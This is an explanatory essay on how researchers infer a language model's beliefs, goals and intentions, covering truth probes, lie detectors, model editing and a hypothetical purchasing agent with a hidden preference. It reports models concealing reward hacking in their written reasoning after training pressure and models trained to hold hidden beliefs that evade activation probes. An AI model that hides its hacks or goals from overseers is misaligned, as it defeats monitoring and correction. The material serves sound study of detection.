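Ren and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest (returning a lost wallet with the cash intact) and others dishonest (falsifying a financial report). Models that placed more value on honesty in these choices tended to lie less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 even counting questions on which they had no consistent belief. A model's stated preferences are therefore related to its behaviour, but not closely.

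Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices indicate they want. The two often differ, partly because people describe their ideals. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles that models state in answer to general questions with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. A model might say that reliability matters more than price and then choose the cheaper supplier in every case.

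A gap between a model's answers to general questions and its choices in specific scenarios need not mean that the model was insincere, because the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that most tests force a model to choose one of two options, even if it is indifferent or unsure. When the researchers allowed neutral answers to the general questions, weak preferences dropped out and the remaining ones matched the model's forced choices in the scenarios much better. When they allowed neutral answers in the scenarios instead, many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers the model could give.

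A choice in an imaginary scenario is also only a verbal answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. They all had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks. This method is better because the choice affects what the model does next. But the choice still reflects belief as well as desire, since a model might pick a task only because it expects to do it well. The agreement between models could also come from similar training as easily as from shared tastes.

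### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more closely connected to the final answer than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses the text as it continues writing. It also seems to show a belief as it forms. But the reasoning is itself output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it describes.

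*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any product. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hacking rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

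Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, Google found that the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Even at the end of the penalised run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning was still worthwhile. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results and adds that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. When a model has more of this control, its silence about a motive is weaker evidence that the motive is absent.

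Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its wording directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common training penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to hack while its reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. This may be because the original model would have written similar reasoning, so keeping it incurred little penalty.

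The company could easily do on purpose what Google did by mistake. If it noticed the agent writing "I would like A to get this order" and retrained it to stop writing such things, the retraining might stop the statements without removing the preference, and the company would then have lost its best evidence of the problem.

### How much a denial is worth

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden goal of helping A. It asks, and the agent denies it. A model with the goal would deny it 95% of the time, and a model without it 99% of the time. (The other 1% might misunderstand the question or start playing a part.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the goal is now

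(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.095 / 0.986 ≈ 0.096

The denial has lowered the probability from 10% to about 9.6%. It is worth so little because both kinds of model nearly always give it. If a model with the goal denied it only 40% of the time, the same answer would lower the probability to about 4.3%. An admission would be much more informative in either case:

| Chance that a model with the goal denies it | Probability of the goal after a denial | Probability of the goal after an admission |
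|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 40% | 4.3% | 87% |

An admission has this effect only because models without the goal rarely make one. If the question sounded like an invitation to play a villain, 5% of models without the goal might claim to have it. If models with the goal also admitted it 5% of the time, an admission would leave the probability that a model has the goal unchanged at 10%.

Asking again may add little evidence. If ten denials were independent, they would lower the probability that the agent has the goal from 10% to about 6.9%. But an agent that has learned to deny its goal will probably deny it every time, so ten denials may provide hardly more evidence than one. The company would do better to change the circumstances so that an agent with the goal is more likely to admit it. It could take the agent out of its usual role, as Ren and colleagues did with GPT-4o, or ask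 before anyone has suggested which answer would be welcome.

The calculation also needs a figure for how often models with a hidden goal deny it, and the company cannot get this by questioning an agent whose goals are unknown. Researchers can estimate it with model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a known goal. But a model may be more willing to admit a goal that researchers gave it for an experiment than one it acquired without anyone noticing.

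## Identifying beliefs in a model's activations

A model can learn to deny a preference, but anyone with a copy of its weights can record all its activations, the numbers it computes while producing the denial. If the company runs the purchasing agent on its own computers, it can read the activations while the agent compares quotations, change some of them and run the same purchase again. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider activations a better place to look for a language model's beliefs than behaviour. A cash prize can encourage a person to state an honest probability, but it is unclear that a language model would care about money. Researchers can, however, reset a model's memory between questions, or edit one internal state and leave the rest alone, which no psychologist can do with a person. The company still has to work out which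 activations, if any, amount to a belief.

### Information and use

Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears whenever supplier A's quotation is the lowest. The pattern carries information about prices, as smoke carries information about fire, but the agent might never use that information. A state represents X only if it carries information about X (the information condition) and the system uses it as information about X (the use condition). The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed both conditions for language models and added that the state must be able to misrepresent X.

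Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain the use condition with a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about whether stock prices will rise or fall. By reversing his advice, the forecaster can make excellent predictions that rely entirely on information from the uncle. These reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

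*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes the vehicle of a representation from its content. The pattern of activations is the vehicle, and *A is the cheapest* may be its content. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, so it is easy to assume that finding a vehicle also establishes what it represents.

### How a probe works

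Researchers usually test the information condition with a probe. To train one to recognise true statements, they collect labelled examples, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each one through the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because attention brings information forward from earlier tokens and never back. The result is a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. A linear probe, the simplest kind, turns this list into a single number:

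p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation in *h*, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The number *b* shifts this sum up or down, and the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. An algorithm adjusts *w* and *b*, leaving the language model unchanged, until *p* is close to 1 for most of the true statements and close to 0 for most of the false ones.

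If a layer had only two activations, training might give *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A statement with activations (2, 1) would get a total of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so *p* would be about 0.82. A statement with activations (0, 1) would get −1.5, and *p* would be about 0.18. On a graph, *w* is an arrow, and statements further in its direction have a higher *p*. A "truth direction" is an arrow of this kind in a space with thousands of dimensions.

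Training the probe fits *p* to the researchers' labels, much as the forecaster fits predictions to the market, so *p* is not necessarily the model's credence. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to tell the two sets of statements apart. A more complicated probe can also compute more of the distinction itself, which makes its success weaker evidence about the model.

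### The Othello network

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A legal move has to trap some of the opponent's discs, so players must know where the black and white discs are. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to predict legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use this network as their main example of representation.

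Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or blank from the network's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This result satisfies the information condition. But the activations also contain information about the list of moves, so a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could have worked out the board from the moves by itself.

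To test whether the network used the representation that the probe had found, the researchers changed the activations so that the probe would read a particular disc as the opposite colour, and then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, so the network could not have memorised them. The network was evidently using the representation.

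The original probes were small neural networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also work well if they classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A researcher's labels can therefore be accurate without matching the distinction the network uses. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that part of the network's skill comes from a collection of shortcuts rather than from a representation of the board.

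Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models also meet the conditions of several other theories of representation. One theory requires the relations between internal states to mirror relations in the world. A linear probe can recover a recognisable map of the world's cities from the activations of Llama 2, which learned only from text. Shai and colleagues found something closer to belief, and very like a credence, in networks they trained on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

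Each of these experiments concerns a single subject. To read a model's beliefs about any subject, including the price of printer paper, researchers would need to find how the model represents truth in general. They could then tell whether the model takes "A is the cheapest" to be true.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a representation:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
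- Coherence: a statement and its negation should get opposite values, rewording should make little difference, and the method should also work for combinations such as "A is cheap and B is slow".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for every subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation, as an agent relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

All four are matters of degree. Requiring accuracy applies the principle of charity to questions with obvious answers. Requiring uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers then wouldn't know where to look on a new one.

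Use is the hardest criterion to test. Adding a true belief should help an honest agent answer accurately, but it should also help a liar deceive. We therefore need some idea of what the model wants before we can predict how the added belief should change its output.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential truth probe in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a neural network with three hidden layers. Azaria and Mitchell tried it at five layers of the models OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They wrote or generated 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had learned only facts about cities would have failed.

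Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for the larger model LLaMA 30B and got good results, with accuracy between 69% and 97% depending on the topic and the layer. They then noticed that the statements contained almost no negations. They wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The ranges below cover three layers of the model:

| Test statements | Statements used for training | Accuracy on scientific facts | Accuracy on companies |
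|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Affirmative, on other topics | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | Affirmative, on other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | All the affirmative ones, plus negated ones from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. By the four standards, the probe is accurate and fairly uniform across topics but badly incoherent. This experiment did not test the fourth standard, use. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe probably detects some other property that coincides with truth in the training set, such as being true and containing no negation.

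Adding negations to the training set would rule out that property but leave many others, such as being true and easy to check online. Researchers can't rule them all out, because they can only label statements whose truth is already settled. "France is hexagonal" has no clear label, and neither does a claim about how a higher minimum wage would affect unemployment. People often most want to know what a model believes in cases like these.

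### A truth plane

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for truth directions with a simpler probe. They used the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones as the direction. True and false statements separated well along it, but the direction for sentences like "Paris is in France" differed from the one for the same sentences with "not" added.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this with two directions, which together form a plane. In simplified form, the activations for a statement are

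h ≈ m + τg + τqs

where *m* is the average for the topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *q* is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The direction *g* marks truth in both kinds of sentence, while *s* reverses when the sentence contains a negation. Truth therefore lies along g + s in affirmative sentences and along g − s in negated ones.

This could explain why some of the earlier probes did worse than guessing. A linear probe trained only on affirmative sentences will learn roughly w = g + s. Among negated sentences, going from a false one to a true one changes the activations by 2(g − s), which changes the probe's total by

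2(g + s)·(g − s) = 2(|g|² − |s|²)

If *s* is longer than *g*, this number is negative, and the probe ranks true negated sentences below false ones. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences can learn *g* alone. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes improved only a little after such training, perhaps because a neural network with three hidden layers can fit its training examples in many other ways.

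A probe that uses *g* is more coherent, at least for negation. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether a model uses the truth direction when it judges statements as true or false. Shifting the model's activations along that direction could make it treat a false statement as true, and the reverse. However, a model might use a belief for more than labelling sentences "true" or "false". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test, in which researchers push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and ask the model what to take on a rainy day. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation also affects its practical advice.

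### Typos, translation and word order

Coherence also requires handling changes in wording, not just negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added typing errors to true and false statements, translated them into French or Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how well true statements could be separated from false ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

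Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording. Scores fell steadily for every model and dataset as the wording became less like ordinary text. They also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in a normal test. Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the altered sentences, so the decline did not come only from applying a probe to text unlike its training data. They conclude that the model's own representation of truth becomes less clear.

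That is a serious problem for anyone using a truth probe, but it may be only weak evidence that the model lacks the belief. Someone who knows that Paris is in France can still be slow to judge a sentence saying so if it is full of typing errors. If the model has not worked out the meaning of a garbled sentence by the last token, it may have the belief without having connected the sentence to it.

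### Looking for truth without labels

All these probes need labels, whereas the company would like to know what the agent believes about a price that nobody has checked. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs none. They turn each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Whatever the right answer is, one statement is true and the other is false, so a probe that detects truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Training looks for the probe with the smallest average value, over all pairs, of the loss

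L = [1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]²

The first term grows as the sum of the two probabilities moves away from 1. Without the second term, a probe could minimise the first by outputting 0.5 every time. The loss is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards probabilities near 0 or 1 even if the model is unsure, so *p* could at best reveal which statements the model accepts, not how confident it is.

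The formula does not refer to truth. If exactly one statement in each pair has some feature, setting *p* to 1 for statements with the feature and 0 for those without it gives a loss of zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. Truth is one such feature. Others are falsehood, containing the word "not", and being what a flat-earther with an opinion on every question would say.

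Subtler features can also satisfy the consistency requirement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to 1. A probe could therefore assign the first probability to x⁺ and the second to x⁻ and meet the requirement perfectly.

Burns and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the "yes" or "no" wording from the activations. They took the "yes" statements and the "no" statements separately, and for each group subtracted the average activations and divided by the standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this aims to remove the most prominent difference within each pair, but that the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

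In the first tests, CCS was often more than 80% accurate and tended to do slightly better than the models' own answers. Its accuracy was much lower, at 62.1%, on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the architecture that chatbots generally use. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, the loss was very low but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, since researchers can always swap the labels "true" and "false" afterwards. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation. At the model's last layer, the average *p* was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group were true.

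CCS builds one part of the coherence standard into its training, and these results suggest that this part is far too weak by itself. CCS also has no way to indicate that a model has no view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) presents a probe with more than two classes, so that a statement can count as neither true nor false. This would suit a purchasing agent that has formed no stable belief about the prices, because a two-way probe would have to classify each statement about them as true or false.

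### Other people's beliefs

A language model has to represent what characters think to continue a story about them, and a probe might pick up one of these representations by mistake. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama 3 70B represents characters' beliefs. Each of their stories has two characters. In one, Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is what Bob believes Carla's container holds, the right answer is "unknown", because he didn't see her fill it.

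The model gives each character, container and drink a sort of serial number that records whether it came first or second in the story. At the word for each drink, it stores the numbers of the matching character and container. When a question names a character and a container, attention uses their numbers to look back for the matching drink. It first retrieves the drink's number and then, a few layers later, the drink itself.

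To check this account, Prakash and colleagues copied activations into an original story, where the right answer was "coffee", from another story, where it was "tea". The other story had different drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order. When they copied the activations at the last token from a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the right answer for neither. This is what should happen if those layers hold only the drink's position, *first drink*. When they copied from layers after 56, the answer changed to "tea", so by then the model had retrieved the drink. If the story says that one character can see the other, a further step adds what the observer has seen.

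For short stories that the model answered correctly, it is well established that the activations carry the information and that the model uses it. But the model represents *Bob believes the bottle contains beer*, which can be true whatever is in the bottle. Similarly, if an email to the purchasing agent says the manager thinks B is the cheapest, the agent could represent that thought and use it to write a tactful reply while believing that A is cheaper. A probe that detects *B is the cheapest* somewhere in the activations does not show whose belief it is.

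It is harder to tell whether a probe detects what the model believes or what people commonly say, because the two agree on most of the statements that researchers can label. Researchers could test this using popular misconceptions that the model can correct. If the probe classified these as true even though the model's considered answers were correct, it would be detecting popularity.

### Probes and role-play

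The line between a model's own view and a character's is less clear when the model plays a flat-earther than when it describes what a flat-earther believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of fifteen characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers defined a model's "default belief" as the answer it gave consistently as an assistant when it had no incentive to lie. They tested whether eight earlier probes scored answers that agreed with this belief above answers that contradicted it.

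In the basic test, every true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant and every false one followed an instruction to play a character. A probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which instruction was present, so the researchers put both answers after the instruction to play a character and ran the probes again. They also tested whether the probes detected obedience rather than truth. They told the model to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, then used the probes to compare "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

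These are AUROC scores for four of the earlier probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | Correct but disobedient answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same, with the statements as a chatbot's replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Reads activations as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
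| Trained on about 130,000 paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.03 means that the probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher, so it was detecting obedience much more than truth. The new probe is also linear. It differs from the others mainly in its training set, which includes cases where the model is instructed to give a false answer, so that truth can be separated from obedience.

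The new probe's training was designed for the problem in the last test, so its perfect score there is no surprise. Its score of 0.98 in the middle column is more impressive, because its training set contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians. This score suggests that the activations still contain information about the ordinary facts while the model plays someone who denies them. The study did not include interventions, so we don't know whether the model *uses* that information during the role-play. There may also be other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests for specific confusions, including obedience, yet scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

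Playing a character openly is also different from hiding a belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the models a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tried the detectors on 13 model organisms trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose written reasoning confirmed the hidden belief. A purchasing agent that secretly favours A is more like these organisms than like a model playing a flat-earther, so the company shouldn't rely on a probe that has caught only lies told on request.

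### Competing answers and the final decision

Researchers who build truth probes usually start with the information condition and then test for use if they can. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) start with use in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input and guides the model's output, whether or not the model takes it to be true.

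In one task, the model reads a false claim, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York", followed by a question about the capital of France. It reasons in writing and then gives a final answer. The researchers measured how strongly Paris and New York were present during the reasoning. They took the activations from one layer at one token, inserted them in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, that position scored 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The average over layers and tokens is the "dominance" of Paris. In questions of this kind, the median difference between the dominance of the true answer and that of the false one was:

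| Text before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

A neutral mention of New York had a small effect, but a false claim had a large one, especially when it came from a good source. The models' final answers also tended to match the dominant concept.

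Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took activations that encoded the answer the model had *not* chosen and repeatedly added them while it was reasoning. Across two models and two tasks, this shifted the relative strength of the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In some of these cases the model also changed its answer, but they counted any such shift as a success even if it did not.

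This is good evidence of use. Accuracy is not required, because the definition allows a belief in something that the model represents as false. The pattern was weaker in the second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, so the evidence of uniformity is only modest. The study did not test coherence under negation.

The definition is also very broad. Chalmers warns that an active concept is not yet a proposition, and a model represents New York even when it writes "New York is obviously wrong". Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If Gemma ends up answering "New York", the dominance score would be high whether Gemma had come to believe the encyclopedia or was just going along with it.

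### Are there separate beliefs to find?

An argument from long before chatbots implies that all of this is a search for something that isn't there. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human minds work like a certain kind of neural network, people have no beliefs. Their premises were:

1. If there are beliefs, they are separate states, each with its own content and its own effects.
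2. A network that spreads its information across all its connections has no such separate states.

The first premise comes from common sense. People can forget one thing and remember everything else. They can also have two good reasons for doing something and act on only one. The purchasing agent may believe both that A is cheapest and that A delivers soonest. Either belief could explain the order, but we assume there is a fact about which one did.

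To support the second premise, Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a tiny network to judge whether sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. All sixteen depended on the same few units and connections, so no part of the network stored just one of them. They then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, and they could find nothing common to both networks that corresponded to the belief that dogs have fur.

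An interpretationist can reject the first premise, because on that view a belief is a pattern in behaviour and needs no separate state inside. A representationalist has to answer the second, and can reply, based on later work on neural networks, that information can be spread out and still be separable. For example, one feature might have the pattern (1, 1) across two units and another the pattern (1, −1). Both features use both units, but the dot product of the two patterns is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, so adding more of one doesn't affect a linear reading of the other. Many researchers think that large networks store huge numbers of features in this way, along directions almost at right angles to one another.

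Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated the appeal to activations and objected that activations soon disappear, whereas beliefs last. The objection has little force against identifying the agent's judgement about today's prices in its activations, because that judgement needs to last only as long as the purchase. It matters more for what a model has learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

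Model editing is the most direct test of whether researchers can separate beliefs in the weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model retrieves a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then altered the weights in one layer so that the model located the tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when the question was worded in many ways, and most of its other answers stayed the same. The edit changes a large table of weights that is also used for other facts, so the storage is still distributed, but the effects are specific enough to be hard to reconcile with the second premise.

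Later studies complicate this result. Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where a fact seems to be located is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that an edited model often fails to draw the consequences of the new fact. People who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy, but an edited model may repeat the new fact and go on reasoning as before. In these cases, the edit fails the coherence standard, so it has changed something narrower than a belief.

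Researchers have also isolated individual steps of reasoning in activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model combines separately stored facts. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a representation of Texas and then uses it to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore has its own content and its own effect, as the first premise requires.

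There may be no single answer to how many such states a model has. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Williams and colleagues explain that, depending on the dictionary's size, researchers can find one feature or several narrower ones in its place. They suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, just as some biologists study organs and others study cells.

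For the purchasing agent, the useful division is between its possible reasons for choosing A. The company could reverse the agent's representation of A as the cheapest while leaving its representation of the delivery times alone, and then change the delivery times while leaving the price alone. If only the first change made the agent order from B, price was its reason. If no one could change either representation without changing the other, Ramsey, Stich and Garon would be right about this agent, even if a probe could read both facts perfectly.

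## Identifying goals and intentions inside a model

If changing the price makes the agent order from B, the company knows that price was a reason for the choice, but not why price matters to the agent. An agent that wants to save the company money will respond to price, and so will one that only wants to please its supervisor. To tell them apart, a researcher has to identify the agent's goals, which is harder than identifying its beliefs.

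Training a probe to detect goals is difficult partly because researchers can't check the labels against facts. For a truth probe, they can label "A is the cheapest" by checking the quotations. They can't label "A should win" this way, because a desire isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. They could instruct a model to favour A in half the training examples and to save money in the other half, but the probe might then detect the instruction, which a model can read without obeying. They could label each example by the supplier the model chose, but a choice reflects belief as well as desire, and the probe might only detect the name the model was about to write. They could also fine-tune one copy of the model to favour A and leave another unchanged, but a probe that distinguished the two copies might be detecting some other effect of the fine-tuning.

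### Wanting, fearing and supposing

Researchers may be able to tell that a model represents something about supplier A, but the same content could be part of a belief or a goal. Chalmers adds that it could be a supposition, which the system adopts briefly to work out what would follow.

The purchasing agent could represent *A gets the contract* because it wants that outcome, fears it, or is checking whether the budget would allow it. The representation could also reflect someone else's wish, since an email from A's sales staff could activate similar content in an impartial agent.

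These attitudes have different effects, which gives researchers something to test. Suppose they have found a pattern of activations that represents *A gets the contract*, and they tell the agent that the contract has gone to B:

| If the pattern is | What should happen to it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that A gets the contract | It should fade | Stop preparing A's paperwork |
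| A desire for A to get it | It should remain | Look for a way to reopen the decision |
| A fear that A will get it | It should weaken | Stop trying to prevent it |
| A supposition | It can remain, as a "what if" | Nothing, beyond finishing the calculation |
| The sales staff's wish | It should stay linked to the sales staff | Perhaps write them a tactful email |

These predictions are rough, because an agent that wants A to win might do nothing if it believes the decision is final. The researchers therefore need to know some of its beliefs before they can recognise its desires. They still have more evidence than someone who sees only the orders, because they can check whether the pattern is there while the agent does nothing.

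### Goals, tendencies and training objectives

A desire inclines an agent to do whatever it believes would bring about what it wants. An intention is closer to a decision. People can want to eat chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat the cake has settled the matter for now. "Goal" is a looser word that covers both. The goals that should concern the company are outcomes the agent pursues in many different circumstances, by whatever means are available.

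Some philosophers associate desire with a longer list of features. Friedman and Duede describe a theory from Schroeder that Cappelen and Dever apply to language models. On this theory, a system that desires an outcome typically acts to bring it about, is pleased when it seems to have happened, believes that it is good, and notices information that bears on it. No single feature is essential, so a system has the desire if it has enough of these features. Researchers could test whether the agent's processing changes when a document mentions A, but it is much harder to see how they would test whether A's success pleases the agent.

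The agent may tend to pick A without having a goal, for example because A's quotation is always at the top of the list. Ward (2026) asks when directive states, which shape what a system does, count as representations. On this account, directive representations help to explain how a system achieves a particular outcome even though conditions inside or outside it vary. This suggests that the company should test the agent by putting obstacles in its way. For example, it could move A to the bottom of the list. If the agent then picks B, it probably had only a habit of choosing the first name. If it still finds A, and asks for an extension when A misses the deadline, it is much more plausible that it has a goal.

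A model's goal can differ from its training objective, which is the score that an algorithm used to adjust the weights. The finished network may not represent that score at all. If a model got high ratings for choosing cheap suppliers, its goal could have become low prices or high ratings, or it could have learned a set of habits that happened to earn high ratings. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but many people want few children or none.

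### One state or many habits

Suppose the agent favours A in every test. One explanation is that a single internal state represents A's winning as a goal and influences all its purchases. Another is that the agent reads A's emails first, rounds A's delivery charges down and overlooks A's late deliveries. Together these habits could favour A in almost every purchase, even if nothing in the network represents that goal.

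An interpretationist would say that both agents want A to win, provided this hypothesis predicts their behaviour well enough. A representationalist would say this only of the agent with the internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of desire also requires dispositions to act, so the internal state alone is not sufficient. They find the evidence inconclusive for language models, although the models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of rich planning that people explain with beliefs and desires.

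The two explanations predict different results from interventions. If one state is responsible, changing it should make the preference disappear everywhere, including in kinds of purchase that nobody has tested. If many habits are responsible, removing one would leave the others, and an unusual purchase might involve none of them. The company can therefore investigate how far the effects of one change spread without first deciding what counts as a goal.

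Friedman and Duede doubt that the tools for looking inside models are enough to answer such questions. They cite Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being part of its neural circuits. Researchers who recorded only neurons would never discover it. This worry applies more to AI agents than to language models, because everything a language model computes passes through activations that researchers can record, while part of an agent is ordinary software. If a script always lists A first, researchers won't find the cause of the agent's preference for A in the network.

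Friedman and Duede also borrow an argument from neuroscience, that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that flight exists. This is a good reason to observe what an agent does before searching for the cause. But it doesn't show that observing behaviour can replace the search, since the agent with one state and the agent with many habits may have bought exactly the same things so far.

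### Five marks of an intention

Most research on attitudes inside language models concerns belief. The philosopher Iwan Williams, a guest on AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, looked for intentions instead. He took five features that philosophers associate with human intentions and compared them with representations that AI researchers had already found:

- Direction: an intention, like a desire, is supposed to make the world match its content.
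- Distance in time: people can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in thirty years.
- Abstraction: an intention to get a well-paid job leaves open which job.
- Commitment: an intention settles a choice between competing desires, excludes incompatible intentions and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: an intention to go on holiday leads to further intentions, such as to buy a ticket.

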